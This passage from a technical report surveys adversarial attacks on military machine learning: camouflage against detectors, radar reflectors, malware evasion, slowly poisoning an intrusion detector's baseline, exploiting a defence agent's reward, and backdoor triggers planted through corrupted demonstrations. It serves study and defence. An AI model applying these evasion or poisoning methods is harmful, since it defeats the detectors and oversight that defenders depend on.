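A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. For example, the manipulated missile detector in the group's mandate answers "nothing there" for the chosen missile, and if training has fixed that answer firmly, randomized smoothing will give it a large certified radius. Testers reduce this problem by reporting certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated size. But certified accuracy will not reveal the manipulation if the chosen missile type is missing from the test set. If that type makes up ten of 1,000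 images, failing on all ten lowers certified accuracy by one percentage point, which looks like ordinary error. Only results broken down by missile type would show that one type has an accuracy of zero.

### Two nations' models in series

Allied forces often have to combine systems. Suppose one nation's model finds vehicles in drone footage and passes them to another nation's model, which decides whether they are hostile. Both have been tested against attacks of the same strength on the same images, and their robust accuracies are 0.90 and 0.80. The chain gives the right result only when both models do. If their failures are independent, its robust accuracy is

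0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

Independence is an assumption that the two scores alone cannot confirm. Out of 100 images, the first model fails on 10 and the second on 20. If they never fail on the same image, the chain fails on 30 images and the result is 0.70. If the second model also fails on all 10 images that the first gets wrong, the chain fails on only 20 and the result is 0.80. The correct figure can be anything from 0.70 to 0.80. For five models in series, each at 0.90, independence would give 0.59, but the possible range is 0.50 to 0.90.

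Attacks often transfer between models, so shared failures are likely, particularly if both nations started from the same public data. Shared failures move a chain's result towards the better end of the range, but they make a backup arrangement, where one correct answer is enough, less reliable. With independent failures, a backup arrangement of the same two models would be right 98% of the time. If every image that defeats the first model also defeats the second, the figure falls to 90% and the backup never helps against attack. A nation that assumes independence would therefore slightly underestimate the chain's reliability and greatly overestimate the backup arrangement's.

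The range of 0.70 to 0.80 also depends on the second model receiving the kind of input it was tested on. In a working chain, its input comes from the first model. An attacker might shift the first model's outline of a vehicle by a few pixels, too little to count as a failure, and so give the second model a badly cropped picture of a kind that nobody tested. The chain could then fall below 0.70. Testing the whole chain under attack would show whether it does.

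Where that is impossible, the nations could at least compare results image by image, because the two percentages don't show how much the failures overlap. These detailed results would be sensitive, since they show which images defeat each nation's model and would help an enemy plan an attack. Allies may therefore prefer to exchange only percentages, even though they cannot determine from them how the combined system will perform.

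### How well the measures fit a real opponent

All three formulas describe an attacker who can change any pixel, but only by a limited amount. A soldier who paints part of a vehicle instead makes almost unlimited changes to a small area of the image. In the linear example, changing 200 pixels from one end of the scale to the other moves the image a straight-line distance of √200, or about 14. This is 44 times the certified radius of 0.32, so the certificate gives no guarantee for the painted vehicle.

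A larger limit would not solve the problem. If testers allowed every change up to a distance of 14, the permitted set would include images that no longer show a vehicle, and no useful model could pass. The limit on pixel changes is a convenient proxy for the requirement that the picture still look the same to a person. A camouflaged vehicle only has to remain usable as a vehicle, a requirement that no norm can express.

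Real attackers also face difficulties that the formulas leave out. A painted pattern has to work at angles and distances that the attacker cannot choose, and after the camera has blurred and compressed the image. Robust accuracy can therefore understate as well as overstate how well a model withstands an attack in the field. A more relevant test would fix the means of attack (the area of paint, and whether the people applying it have seen the model) and report how often the detector misses the vehicle at each height and angle. Such tests cost much more than digital ones and cover only the patterns that the testers thought of.

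As with the two allied models, individual scores do not determine the combined result when a detector looks at the same vehicle several times. If it finds a painted vehicle in 40% of frames, it would have a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance of finding it at least once in three independent looks. But the same paint is in every frame, and if it defeats the model once it will probably do so again. In the worst case, the chance stays at 40%.

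The pixel-based measures are still useful for comparisons. A model that fails when every pixel changes by two grey levels has something wrong with it, whether or not an enemy could make that change, and engineers can track whether the next version does better. The measures are least suited to security risk assessment, the third use listed, because that requires a number that represents what a particular opponent can do.

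A year after the symposium, Granak and colleagues concluded from STO work on command and control that artificial intelligence remained a heuristic process "with no current means to verify the output". Certified radii are a partial exception, because they rigorously verify that the output is stable against small changes to the input. They do not guarantee that the output is correct, so an operator still cannot be sure that an object identified as a tank is really a tank.

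### Standards and later measurement work

Standards writers have since taken up both proof and sampling. The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 sets out how to use statistical methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It draws requirements from a 2023 part of the same series on formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Randomized smoothing combines the two approaches. It uses a proof to derive the radius from a probability, but estimates that probability from samples, so the certificate always carries a small chance of being wrong. A laboratory that reports a radius should therefore also report the confidence level and the number of samples.

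The draft also depends on ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard behind the definition of robustness that de Marchi and colleagues used. The European Defence Agency refers to the European edition of the same standard for robustness in its list of trustworthiness properties for military artificial intelligence. The symposium paper's starting point has thus become the usual one in Europe, although the phrase "under any circumstances" in the definition leaves the tester to choose the strength, norm and type of attack.

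The agency's list also covers consistency of measurement, which matters for the attacks described above because many of them start at random points. The agency defines reproducibility as the degree to which the same inputs and engineering process give the same or similar results, and suggests the standard deviation as a measure. The standard deviation is useful for showing that a test was stable, but reporting the average of several attacks would be a mistake because the attacker can keep the best result.

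The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) places risk assessment within the acquisition process, in a chapter on testing and evaluation over a system's whole life. This is close to the life-cycle approach of the symposium paper, with more attention to procurement. The white paper's risk analysis treats adversarial attacks as a security risk and argues that assessing robustness requires a clear understanding of the model's vulnerabilities. It makes sense to start there, because a tester who knows how an opponent could reach the system can choose an attack worth measuring. Starting from the standard pixel limits may lead the tester to measure precisely an attack that nobody would attempt.

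Researchers outside defence also interpret robustness differently across domains and contexts, according to a survey by Corti, Balayn and colleagues, who propose a reconciled terminology. They sort the literature in three ways, one of which is by the phase of the machine-learning process in which a method acts. This resembles the NATO authors' division by life-cycle stage. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University in Sweden, studies adversarial robustness together with privacy and reproducibility in safety-critical systems. Armed forces also have reason to consider robustness and privacy together, because a model that correctly identifies vehicles painted to fool it may still reveal which secret photographs its owners used to train it.

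## Attacks on image and radar recognition

Fooling a recognition model is harder on a battlefield than with a stored image, where an attacker can edit the pixels and see at once whether the answer changes. A battlefield attacker has to change a vehicle, a uniform or a radar echo, and cannot control the distance, angle or light when the enemy's sensor records it. Attackers usually have no access to the enemy's model either, so they have to design the attack on a substitute, and it may not work on the real one.

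The 2021 IST-190 symposium included the paper *Adversarial Machine Learning and the Future Hybrid Battlespace*. SET-283, an activity of the sensors and electronics panel, published a report in 2025 on machine-learning target recognition in radar images. In May 2026, researchers from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German applied research institute, presented adversarial camouflage at IST-224, the IST panel's conference in Bath.

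### From pixels to objects

For a stored image x, the attacker looks for a small change δ that lowers the detector's score, s(x + δ). For an object, the attacker looks for a pattern p that lowers

the average of s(I(p, v)) over the expected views v

where I(p, v) is the image that the camera records of the pattern from view v. A view includes the distance, the angle, the light and the weather, so the attacker has to find a compromise among thousands of images.

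Averaging the detection probability over all viewing directions can make painting a vehicle look more effective than it is. Suppose a detector finds a painted vehicle with a probability of 0.2 from half of all directions and 0.8 from the other half. The average is 0.5, but a drone that circles the vehicle will soon reach a direction from which the paint hardly works. In the field, the observer gets repeated tries, whereas with a stored image the attacker can try many changes and keep the best one.

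Distance also limits the attacker. If one pixel covers 5 centimetres of a vehicle at 500 metres, it covers 20 centimetres at two kilometres, and a pattern made of 10-centimetre cells blurs into an even tone. Larger cells stay visible from farther away, but fewer fit. A vehicle side of 15 square metres has room for 1,500 cells of 10 centimetres but only 94 of 40 centimetres. An evasion attack relies on the combined effect of many small changes, so an attacker who designs for long range gives up much of that advantage.

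*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) groups attacks by how much of the object's surface they alter. Tiny changes work well against classifiers, which label a whole image, but generally less well against detectors, which must also locate objects. Patches can be effective, but their high contrast makes them easy for people to notice. Altering the whole surface gives attackers the most freedom, but they usually design the pattern in a simulator, and it may work less well on a real vehicle.

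### Camouflage that works against a person detector

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), the Fraunhofer paper from Bath, aims to make adversarial patterns less conspicuous. Its patterns look like splinter camouflage, with irregular patches of a few flat colours. They are based on Voronoi diagrams, in which points are scattered over a surface and each spot takes the colour of the nearest point. The colours are fixed, and the optimization moves only the points. With 256 points there are 512 numbers to adjust, compared with 196,608 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. This restriction makes the patterns look plausible but removes most of the attack's freedom.

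They measured the effect by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. They averaged the score over ten thresholds for how closely the detector's box must fit the person. The score can therefore fall because boxes fit badly as well as because people are missed, and a score of 0.26 does not mean that the detector found 26% of the people.

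The control was a random pattern in the same colours. A control is needed because any patch over a person hides part of the body, which makes detection harder even if the pattern is not adversarial. Each cell below gives the score with random patterns, then with optimized ones.

| Colour palette | Patch placed over people in photographs | Worn as clothing, original backgrounds | Worn as clothing, new backgrounds |
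|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Spring | 0.45 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.29 | 0.86 → 0.47 |
| Coastal | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.59 → 0.26 | 0.88 → 0.43 |
| Sahara | 0.45 → 0.39 | 0.61 → 0.26 | 0.86 → 0.51 |
| Urban 1 | 0.45 → 0.42 | 0.65 → 0.29 | 0.88 → 0.40 |
| Night 1 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.70 → 0.26 | 0.89 → 0.38 |

Patches placed over people had little more effect than a random pattern. When an adversarial pattern replaced all of a person's clothing and the original background was kept, the score fell by more than half for every palette. The clothing tests used computer-rendered people because the data set had to show exactly which pixels were clothing.

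The drops were larger on the new backgrounds, up to 0.51 for the Night 1 palette, because the detector's score with random patterns rose more than its score under attack. This was probably because cutting out the figures left a visible edge around them. The attack was not stronger on the new backgrounds, since the detector's score under attack was higher there than on the original ones for all five palettes. For Night 1, the detector under attack kept 37% of its random-pattern score on the original backgrounds and 43% on the new ones.

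The researchers optimized the patterns on one detector in the YOLO family, a widely used series of fast detectors, and then tried them on others. The average drop was about 0.37. Among YOLOv9 detectors, it ranged from 0.18 for one version to 0.50 for a smaller one, so an attacker who knows that the enemy uses YOLOv9 but not which size could badly misjudge the result. Because all these detectors belong to one family and learned from the same public photographs, a military detector trained on secret images would be a harder test of whether the patterns transfer.

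Colour mattered as much as shape. Giving an optimized pattern a different palette removed most of the effect, and the pattern tolerated only limited changes to a single colour. Fading, mud and dusk also change colours, though not in the same way as a new palette, so the result gives reason to doubt that the patterns would work outdoors but does not measure how well they would. The researchers did not print or photograph any of the patterns, and they state that they do not claim physical stealth. They propose the method for testing one's own detectors and as a possible basis for decoys.

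### Vehicles and scale models

Work on vehicles has moved somewhat closer to physical tests. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) describes a pattern that covers a simulated vehicle's whole surface and is optimized for many weather conditions and camera positions. It reports an improvement of about 14% over the best earlier method in reducing car detection, and reports that the attack remains effective across weather, viewing angles and distances. This weakens the objection that such patterns work only from the front and in good light, at least for conditions that the simulator reproduces.

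For its physical test, *CNCA* (2024) used two 1:12 scale model cars, one with ordinary paint and one with a camouflage designed against an older YOLO detector. It tested both cars on that detector and four others. A model at this scale photographed from 5 metres looks as large as a real car at 60 metres, and the camera would have to be 100 metres away to match a drone's view from 1,200 metres. Scale models include the effects of real paint, light and lenses, which a simulator can get wrong, but they leave out the haze and vibration of a long-range picture and the dirt on a vehicle in use.

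Thermal cameras can also be attacked, but they respond to surface temperature, so the attacker has to use insulation instead of ink. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* reviews earlier work that used clothing with patches of aerogel, a very light insulating material, arranged in a pattern like a QR code. The clothing fooled thermal detectors even when the wearer was moving.

### Why radar is different

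Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from microwaves. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it moves, records the echoes from successive positions, and combines them into one picture much sharper than its small antenna could otherwise produce. SAR works at night and through cloud and smoke. Automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data, is especially useful for SAR images because people find them hard to read.

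Paint that fools a camera generally doesn't affect radar, because radar wavelengths are typically a few centimetres, tens of thousands of times longer than those of visible light, and the strength of the echo depends on shape, material and angle. The attacker also can't set pixels one by one. SAR adds up echoes as waves, so two equal echoes produce four times the intensity of one if they arrive in step, and none if they arrive exactly out of step. In principle, an attacker could darken part of a vehicle in the image by adding an echo that cancels the vehicle's own. But the signal travels to the vehicle and back, so at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, moving the source of the added echo 7.5 millimetres towards the radar turns cancellation into reinforcement. The radar's movement also changes the distances constantly. A digital attack that darkens a few chosen pixels may therefore be impossible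 to reproduce physically, except by covering those parts of the vehicle with absorbing material.

Adding bright spots is much easier. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles to each other, sends a radar pulse back towards its source from a wide range of directions. It needs no power and emits no signal of its own. Its strongest echo grows with the fourth power of its edge length, so doubling the edge makes the echo sixteen times stronger.

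Attacks on radar recognition also avoid two constraints that apply to camouflage. Sunlight doesn't matter, because the radar supplies its own illumination. The attack also doesn't have to look natural, because few people can interpret the image without software. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a study from Adelaide University in Australia, makes this second point.

Earlier studies of reflector attacks assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction and could aim every reflector at the radar. Lemeire and colleagues dropped this assumption and simulated the reflected signal from a range of directions. Four reflectors on and around the target fooled a recognition network designed for SAR in 69.1% of cases. This was a white-box attack, so the figure indicates the network's weakness more than what an enemy without the model could do. They also report that nobody has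 physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system and that every evaluation in the field uses simulation.

"Fooled" here means that the network assigned the target to the wrong type. In a working system, one stage usually finds objects that stand out and another classifies them. Reflectors might spoil the classification but make the vehicle easier to find, because they add bright spots. They would then help an attacker who wants a tank to pass for something less valuable, but not one who wants to hide it.

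### Radar data and natural variation

Results on radar recognition depend heavily on one public data set. MSTAR, which the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1990s, shows mostly military vehicles on grass. In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, Milligan reports that accuracies on MSTAR often exceed 95% and questions how representative the data set still is. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, from Cranfield University in Britain, points out that some methods classified MSTAR images well even when the targets were hidden. These methods must have used background features that happened to correlate with the type of vehicle.

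A network with this flaw would fail when the same tank moved to a different field, even without an attack. The flaw also complicates attack research. If reflectors change the ground around a vehicle and the network relies on that ground, the attack may succeed for a reason that would not apply to a better-trained network. A tester could check for the flaw by hiding the vehicle in the images. If accuracy stays high, the data need fixing before anyone measures an attack.

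More measured data would help, but collecting and labelling them is prohibitively expensive, according to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*. Developers therefore train on simulated images, which contain the simulator's assumptions. The SAMPLE set pairs simulated and measured images of the same targets so that researchers can see how well training on one carries over to the other. This comparison tests how well a model handles natural variation, but it doesn't test resistance to attack.

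### Defences and what they cost

TNO, the Dutch applied research organization, published *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a survey in which Brink, van Stijn and colleagues sort defences from the research literature by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. The survey is about cyber systems, but many of the defences come from image recognition, and the limits it describes also apply to sensors. It does not test the defences or give measurements of how much they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

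Adversarial training is limited as a defence because developers don't know every future attack. They have to choose examples that represent the attacks they expect, and Brink and colleagues recommend repeating the training periodically with new ones. For a person detector, the examples could include splinter patterns in many palettes. Such training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, because the model stops using some details that are informative but easy to manipulate.

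Input checks alter or inspect an image before the model uses it. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours and smooths differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes small changes. In the tests that Brink and colleagues cite, some attacks failed or became much weaker. A system can also run the model on both the original and the squeezed image and raise an alarm if the outputs differ.

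The linear classifier from the first section shows why this may not be enough. Suppose the check rounds 256 grey levels to 8, in steps of 32. After rounding, a change of about 5 levels has no effect on most pixels, but it pushes roughly 5 in 32 of them across a boundary, and each of those moves by a full step of 32. If the pixel values are spread evenly over the scale, the average change is still 5 levels. The attacker's total of 2.0 barely changes, so the classifier gets both versions of the image wrong and the check misses the attack. Rounding helps more when most pixel values are far from a boundary, or when the attack depends on a precise arrangement of small values. It should do little against camouflage made of large, flat areas of colour.

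When attacks are rare, a check for them can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If 10 images in 10,000 are under attack, a check that catches 90% of attacked images and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones raises about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real. Discarding every flagged image would lose about 1% of the ordinary ones, and sending the flagged images to an analyst would mean about twelve to examine for each attack found.

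Brink and colleagues expect defences that hide the gradient to stop only less well-informed attackers. They also describe ensembles, in which several models vote, so an attack has to work on most of them at once. The Fraunhofer results suggest that an ensemble of similar detectors would add less protection than its size implies, because a pattern designed for one detector also worked on the others.

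Different sensors should fail more independently than different models, because ink does not change a radar echo and a metal reflector near a tank is visible to a camera. Performance then depends heavily on how the system combines the sensors' reports. Suppose that under attack a camera finds a vehicle 40% of the time and a radar 80%, each gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and their errors are independent.

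| Rule | Finds the attacked vehicle | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Report if either sensor does | 88% | 9.75% |
| Report only if both do | 32% | 0.25% |

If the system reports a vehicle when either sensor detects one, an attacker must defeat both sensors to hide it, but operators get almost twice as many false alarms on ordinary days as a single sensor gives. A commander who wants few false alarms will prefer to require detection by both sensors, but an attacker can then hide a vehicle by defeating only the weaker one.

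Certified methods give a guarantee only for the kind of change that the proof covers. One way to extend them from small pixel changes to patches is to classify many narrow strips of the image separately and count the votes. If a patch can touch at most 14 of 100 strips, it can switch at most 14 votes from the leading answer to a rival. That shrinks the lead by up to 28 votes, so the answer is safe when the lead is more than 28. Classifying each strip without the rest of the image usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Camouflage that covers the whole vehicle touches every strip that shows any of it, so the method gives no useful guarantee against it.

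Developers can also limit how sharply a model's score responds to any change in its input. Brink and colleagues consider Parseval networks, which build this limit into training, one of the most promising approaches, but note that they take a lot of computation. If the score can change by at most 1 for each unit of straight-line distance between inputs, an image that scores 1.5 is safe up to a distance of 1.5. Painting part of a vehicle would easily change the image by more than that.

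### Adversarial patterns or ordinary camouflage

In *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), Strom, a US major, argues that the United States should invest in attacks on machine learning so that its forces can deceive an enemy's AI. Strom expects AI to change warfare fundamentally and thinks the Department of Defense has probably put too little money into it. Strom bases the argument on how important the enemy's AI will become, but it also depends on whether such attacks work outside the laboratory. The evidence that they do comes mainly from digital tests and scale models for cameras, and only from simulation for SAR.

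Sceptics can argue that armies already have cheaper ways to defeat a sensor. A net or smoke screen works against people as well as machines, requires no knowledge of the enemy's model, and keeps working when the enemy retrains that model. If a net halves the chance of detection by any observer, while an adversarial pattern cuts it by 60% for a vulnerable machine but not at all for a person, the pattern is better only when more than five-sixths of observations come from vulnerable machines. Few armies can count on that today, although a drone that steers itself in its last seconds has no human observer during that time.

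However, the two approaches can sometimes be combined. An army that already prints camouflage pays for the cloth and ink whatever the pattern, so an adversarial version mainly adds a design cost, spread over every uniform. The Fraunhofer comparison used a random camouflage-like pattern in the same colours as its control, and changing only the arrangement of the patches lowered the detector's score from 0.70 to 0.26 in the best case. Even a quarter of that effect outdoors would justify the design cost, provided that the new pattern hid soldiers from people as well as the old one did, which would need a separate test. Van der Burg and colleagues, whose work the Fraunhofer paper reviews, found that detectors such as YOLO can stand in for human observers when testing camouflage, but that their results differed from those of human observers at close range.

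The difference between old and new methods is even smaller for radar. Lemeire and colleagues describe reflector attacks as a form of passive jamming, and corner reflectors have long served as decoys. Machine learning adds a calculation of where to put them. A reflector placed without that calculation can still create a false target or clutter the image, whichever network the enemy uses. To show that the calculation is worthwhile, a field trial would have to compare reflectors placed by calculation with the same number placed by an experienced soldier. A real radar would have to fly past at an angle that neither the soldier nor the people doing the calculation knew in advance.

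## Attacks on machine learning in cyber defence and on learning agents

Unlike a painted vehicle, a malicious program reaches the detector exactly as the attacker made it, but the altered file must still work as intended. Defenders have to keep retraining their detectors because software changes so quickly, and some of the training material comes from attackers.

Task group IST-163 worked on deep learning for cyber defence from 2018 to 2022. Two papers at the 2021 IST-190 symposium dealt with the related case of programs that learn to act by trial and error or by copying an expert.

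### Civilian detectors and military networks

IST-163 set out to find the gaps between civilian products and military needs. Most of these products are either malware detectors, which estimate whether a file is malicious, or intrusion detectors, which do the same for network traffic or events in computer logs. Commercial suppliers train both on data they collect from their customers.

That probably explains much of the gap. A supplier with millions of customers sees most common malware soon after it appears, but a military network carries radar tracks and radio messages, which an office network doesn't. The owner of a secret network also cannot send suspicious files to a supplier's cloud service for further analysis. And a hostile state may write malware for a single target, so no other customer will have seen it.

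Military exercises can supply some of the missing data. In *Cyber Threat Prediction with Machine Learning*, Kok, Ilic Mestric and colleagues at the NATO Communications and Information Agency used event data from a NATO interoperability exercise in which a red team attacked a simulated network and a blue team defended it. They tried to detect advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time). Their techniques included auto-encoding and clustering, neither of which needs labelled examples. An auto-encoder compresses each record into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. If it has learned mostly from ordinary records, it rebuilds unusual ones badly, so a large error is a reason to examine a record more closely. Clustering groups similar events and identifies those that fit no group.

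Exercise data are easier to label than live data because the red team knows what it did and when. But attacks are far more common in an exercise than on a working network, which can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones. If 10% of events in the exercise are malicious, 99% of its alarms are correct, but on a live network where one event in 100,000 is malicious, fewer than 1% are. A detector may also learn the habits of one red team, such as the addresses it attacks from, much as some radar classifiers learned to recognise the grass around the tanks.

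### The altered file must still work

In an image attack, testers limit the size of the change so that the picture still looks the same to a person. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so an attacker on a malware detector can make the file ten times larger if that helps. The limit is on behaviour. For a malicious file x, the attacker looks for an alteration t that satisfies two conditions:

score(t(x)) < the alarm threshold, and t(x) still does what x does

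The second condition rules out most small changes. Changing one byte of a program's instructions may well make the program crash, whereas changing one pixel by one grey level only slightly alters a picture. The gradient is also less useful here. An attacker can use it to find which properties of a file raise the score, but there may be no working program with the properties it indicates.

Attackers can evade some malware detectors by adding harmless text to a malicious file. Suppose a simple detector adds 1.2 to a file's score if the file can encrypt documents and 0.8 if it can delete backups, subtracts 0.02 for each harmless piece of text in the file, and raises an alarm if the score is above zero. A piece of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that does both and contains ten such texts scores 1.8. The attacker cannot remove either function without ruining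 the attack, but can add 90 lines from a cookery book. This lowers the score to zero, so the detector raises no alarm, and the ransomware works as before because it never uses the added lines.

The defender can block this by allowing no negative weights. Nothing the attacker adds will then lower the score, but the detector also can't use evidence that a file is harmless. A legitimate backup tool, which also encrypts documents and deletes old backups, gets the same score of 2.0 as the ransomware, and the administrator has to approve it by hand. That may be tolerable on a network with a short list of permitted software, and many military networks are closer to this than a university network is.

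Attackers can also get around this rule by compressing or encrypting the malicious part of the program, so that the detector can examine only the small routine that unpacks it. A detector could analyse the unpacked program by running the file in an isolated environment and monitoring its behaviour, but this takes longer, and the program may check for signs of such an environment and not run its malicious code there.

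An attacker trying to evade an intrusion detector faces different limits. Altered traffic has to follow the network protocol and get a useful reply from the machine at the other end. The attacker can delay packets or send extra ones but cannot change what the victim's machines send back. Evasion often slows the attacker down. If an alarm sounds when a computer sends out more than 50 megabytes an hour, an intruder who wants to steal 10 gigabytes can stay below the limit, but the theft takes at least 200 hours. During that time an analyst might notice other signs of the intrusion. A tester could therefore reasonably report how much a detector slows an intruder down, which a norm on the size of a change would not capture.

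These limits also affect how far to trust a published success rate. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 malicious files. The detector misses 700 of them, but only 210 of those still run and do harm, so the attack succeeds on 21% of the files. A tester who altered only the list of properties that the detector reads, without building the files, would report 70%.

Unlike the soldier with a paint brush, an attacker who buys a commercial detector can test files against it in private as often as necessary, and a version that passes will also pass on the victim's computer if the settings match. If a detector runs only on military networks, attackers cannot test against it until a copy leaks, though they can practise on a substitute with less certainty. The advantage is also short-lived, because once defenders have found a file, they can block exact copies of it everywhere without machine learning. Attackers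 respond by producing a new variant for each target.

### Retraining lets the attacker in

Training data for malware detectors goes out of date much faster than pictures of tanks, which stay useful for years, because new programs, both harmful and harmless, keep replacing old ones. Owners therefore retrain their detectors on recent files and traffic. An attacker can supply some of this data simply by attacking, and so can poison the training set without breaking into the developer's laboratory.

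A detector that learns what is normal on a network is especially exposed. Suppose one computer sends out 100 megabytes a day, and the alarm sounds at 1.5 times the normal level. Each week the system updates the normal level, giving 80% of the weight to the old value and 20% to the past week's average, provided that no alarm sounded. An intruder now adds traffic so that the total stays just under the alarm. Each week the normal level is multiplied by

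0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1

After eight weeks the alarm limit has risen from 150 to about 320 megabytes a day, and after 24 weeks to nearly 1,480. No single week looks unusual. If the defender also compares each week with a fixed reference from a period known to be clean, the growth is obvious. But legitimate growth also shows up, such as the extra traffic when a headquarters starts holding video conferences, and someone has to tell the two apart.

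An attacker can also try to cause false alarms by building malware that contains large parts of a legitimate logistics program. After retraining on this malware, the defender's own detector may treat those parts as signs of malware and block the logistics program. If this happens twice during an operation, the commander may order the detector switched off.

The IST-178 participants had good reason to worry about accepting data only from known repositories, because carefully checked repositories are usually late to add the newest malware. A compromise is to hold new samples for a few weeks before training on them, leaving time to correct wrong labels with other evidence. The detector misses more new malware during those weeks, which a bank might accept more readily than a military headquarters in wartime.

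### Agents that learn by trial and error

Malware and intrusion detectors give an opinion, and a person or another program decides what to do. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to choose the actions itself. It observes a situation, acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The usual aim is to make this sum as large as possible on average:

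r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the current reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The factor γ (gamma) is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber-Security*, by Abraham, de Vel and Montague, is a scoping study for an Australian defence research project on attacks against learning agents. The project involved teams from the University of Melbourne, Swinburne University and Data61, part of the national research agency CSIRO. The Defence Science and Technology Group, which employed all three writers, chose to focus on reinforcement learning because defence increasingly uses it in decision-making systems and cyber security. Its examples from cyber security are malware detection and autonomous operations, in which an agent might disconnect an infected computer without waiting for a person. Australia is not a NATO member,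 but Australians co-wrote one of the two IST-190 papers.

An attacker can falsify what a learning agent observes, as in an evasion attack, or tamper with its rewards during training, a form of poisoning. An attacker can also exploit a reward that nobody has tampered with. Suppose an agent defends a network and loses 1 point for each hour that an intruder controls a computer, and 0.1 for each hour that it keeps a computer disconnected. Looking one hour ahead, it does best to disconnect any computer whose estimated chance of being compromised is above 10%. An attacker who plants weak signs of intrusion on 50 computers, enough to raise the estimate for each from 2% to 12%, can get the agent to disconnect all 50 without breaking into any of them.

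Discounting later rewards gives patient attackers an opening. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, harm 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full size in the agent's decisions. The agent therefore has little incentive to act against an intruder who lies dormant at first, as advanced persistent threats typically do. Increasing γ to 0.999 raises this weight to about 61% but makes training slower and less stable.

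In the most distinctive attack on agents, an opponent trains a program, called an adversarial policy, to behave in ways that make the agent fail, without altering any data. An attacker with a fixed copy of the agent can train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. One who can only watch the agent can first train an imitation of it from recordings and practise against that. The winning behaviour need not be skilful by normal standards, as long as it leads the agent into situations its training never covered. Input checks of the kind that protect image classifiers will not help, because every observation the agent receives is genuine.

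### Capture the flag and the value of varied opponents

*Opposed Artificial Intelligence*, by authors from the United States, Britain and Australia, used a capture-the-flag game and a competition to study learning against an active opponent. In the basic game, each side protects a flag and tries to take the other's. The paper came out of the AI Strategic Challenge, a programme that those three countries run with Canada and New Zealand under The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research arrangement.

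A small version of such a game shows why the choice of training opponents matters. The attacker goes left or right, and the defender guards one side. The table gives the attacker's chance of reaching the flag.

| | Defender guards left | Defender guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes left | 10% | 60% |
| Attacker goes right | 90% | 10% |

A defending agent that trains only against attackers who go right learns to always guard the right. It loses the flag only 10% of the time in training, but an opponent who has watched a few rounds goes left and succeeds 60% of the time. Against an opponent who adapts, the defender's best strategy is to choose a side at random each round, guarding the left 38% of the time and the right otherwise. The attacker then succeeds about 41% of the time whichever way it goes.

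An agent with a reported failure rate of 10% can therefore be worse than one with a reported rate of 41%. The useful figure is the agent's result against an opponent trained specifically to beat the finished agent. Like robust accuracy, this figure is reliable only if the attack used to measure it is strong.

Two agents that train against each other may not reach the balanced strategy. If each learns only to beat the other's latest version, the defender moves to the right, the attacker moves to the left, the defender follows, and the cycle repeats while both appear to improve. Developers can break the cycle by keeping earlier versions and training each new agent against all of them, but these opponents still come from one laboratory and reflect one team's ideas about how to play.

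A competition helps because other people design the opponents and want to win, but the results depend on who enters. An agent can finish first by beating weak entries heavily, yet lose every time to the one opponent that exploits its flaw. For a military user, the results of every pairing would be more useful than the ranking, and a prize for finding flaws in the winning agent afterwards might be more useful than either.

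### Corrupted demonstrations

An agent that learns by trial and error fails many times, so training it on a working network or a real vehicle is risky. Imitation learning is an alternative in which the agent learns from recordings of experts. *Playing Games to Learn Robustly from Adversarial Expert Demonstrations*, the other IST-190 paper, dealt with training when some of the recordings are corrupted.

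An expert who is tired, or who knows the task but not the robot, may accidentally record something unsafe among many good demonstrations. A malicious demonstrator can do this deliberately and choose the situation in which the agent will misbehave. The choice matters because few demonstrations cover rare situations. Suppose a developer has 50 demonstrations, five of them malicious, and in each situation the agent copies what most of the relevant demonstrations do. Where all 50 apply, the agent follows the 45 honest ones. But if only three honest demonstrations include a lost radio link, and all five malicious ones do, the agent follows the malicious ones when it loses its link. It would behave as intended until then, and an enemy could trigger the unsafe behaviour by jamming its radio.

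A corrupted demonstration may also be correct for 95 steps out of 100, so discarding the whole recording wastes good data, which matters when demonstrations are few. Keeping the errors is harmful too, because they accumulate. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one, and after a mistake it may be in a situation that no expert recorded.

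Game theory suits the problem because the attacker's best choice depends on how carefully the learner checks, and the reverse. Suppose a check on a demonstration costs the learner 1 and always finds corruption, while accepting a corrupted demonstration costs 20. The attacker gains 20 from each success and loses 5 when caught. If the learner checks a share c of the demonstrations at random, corruption stops paying when

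20 × (1 − c) = 5 × c

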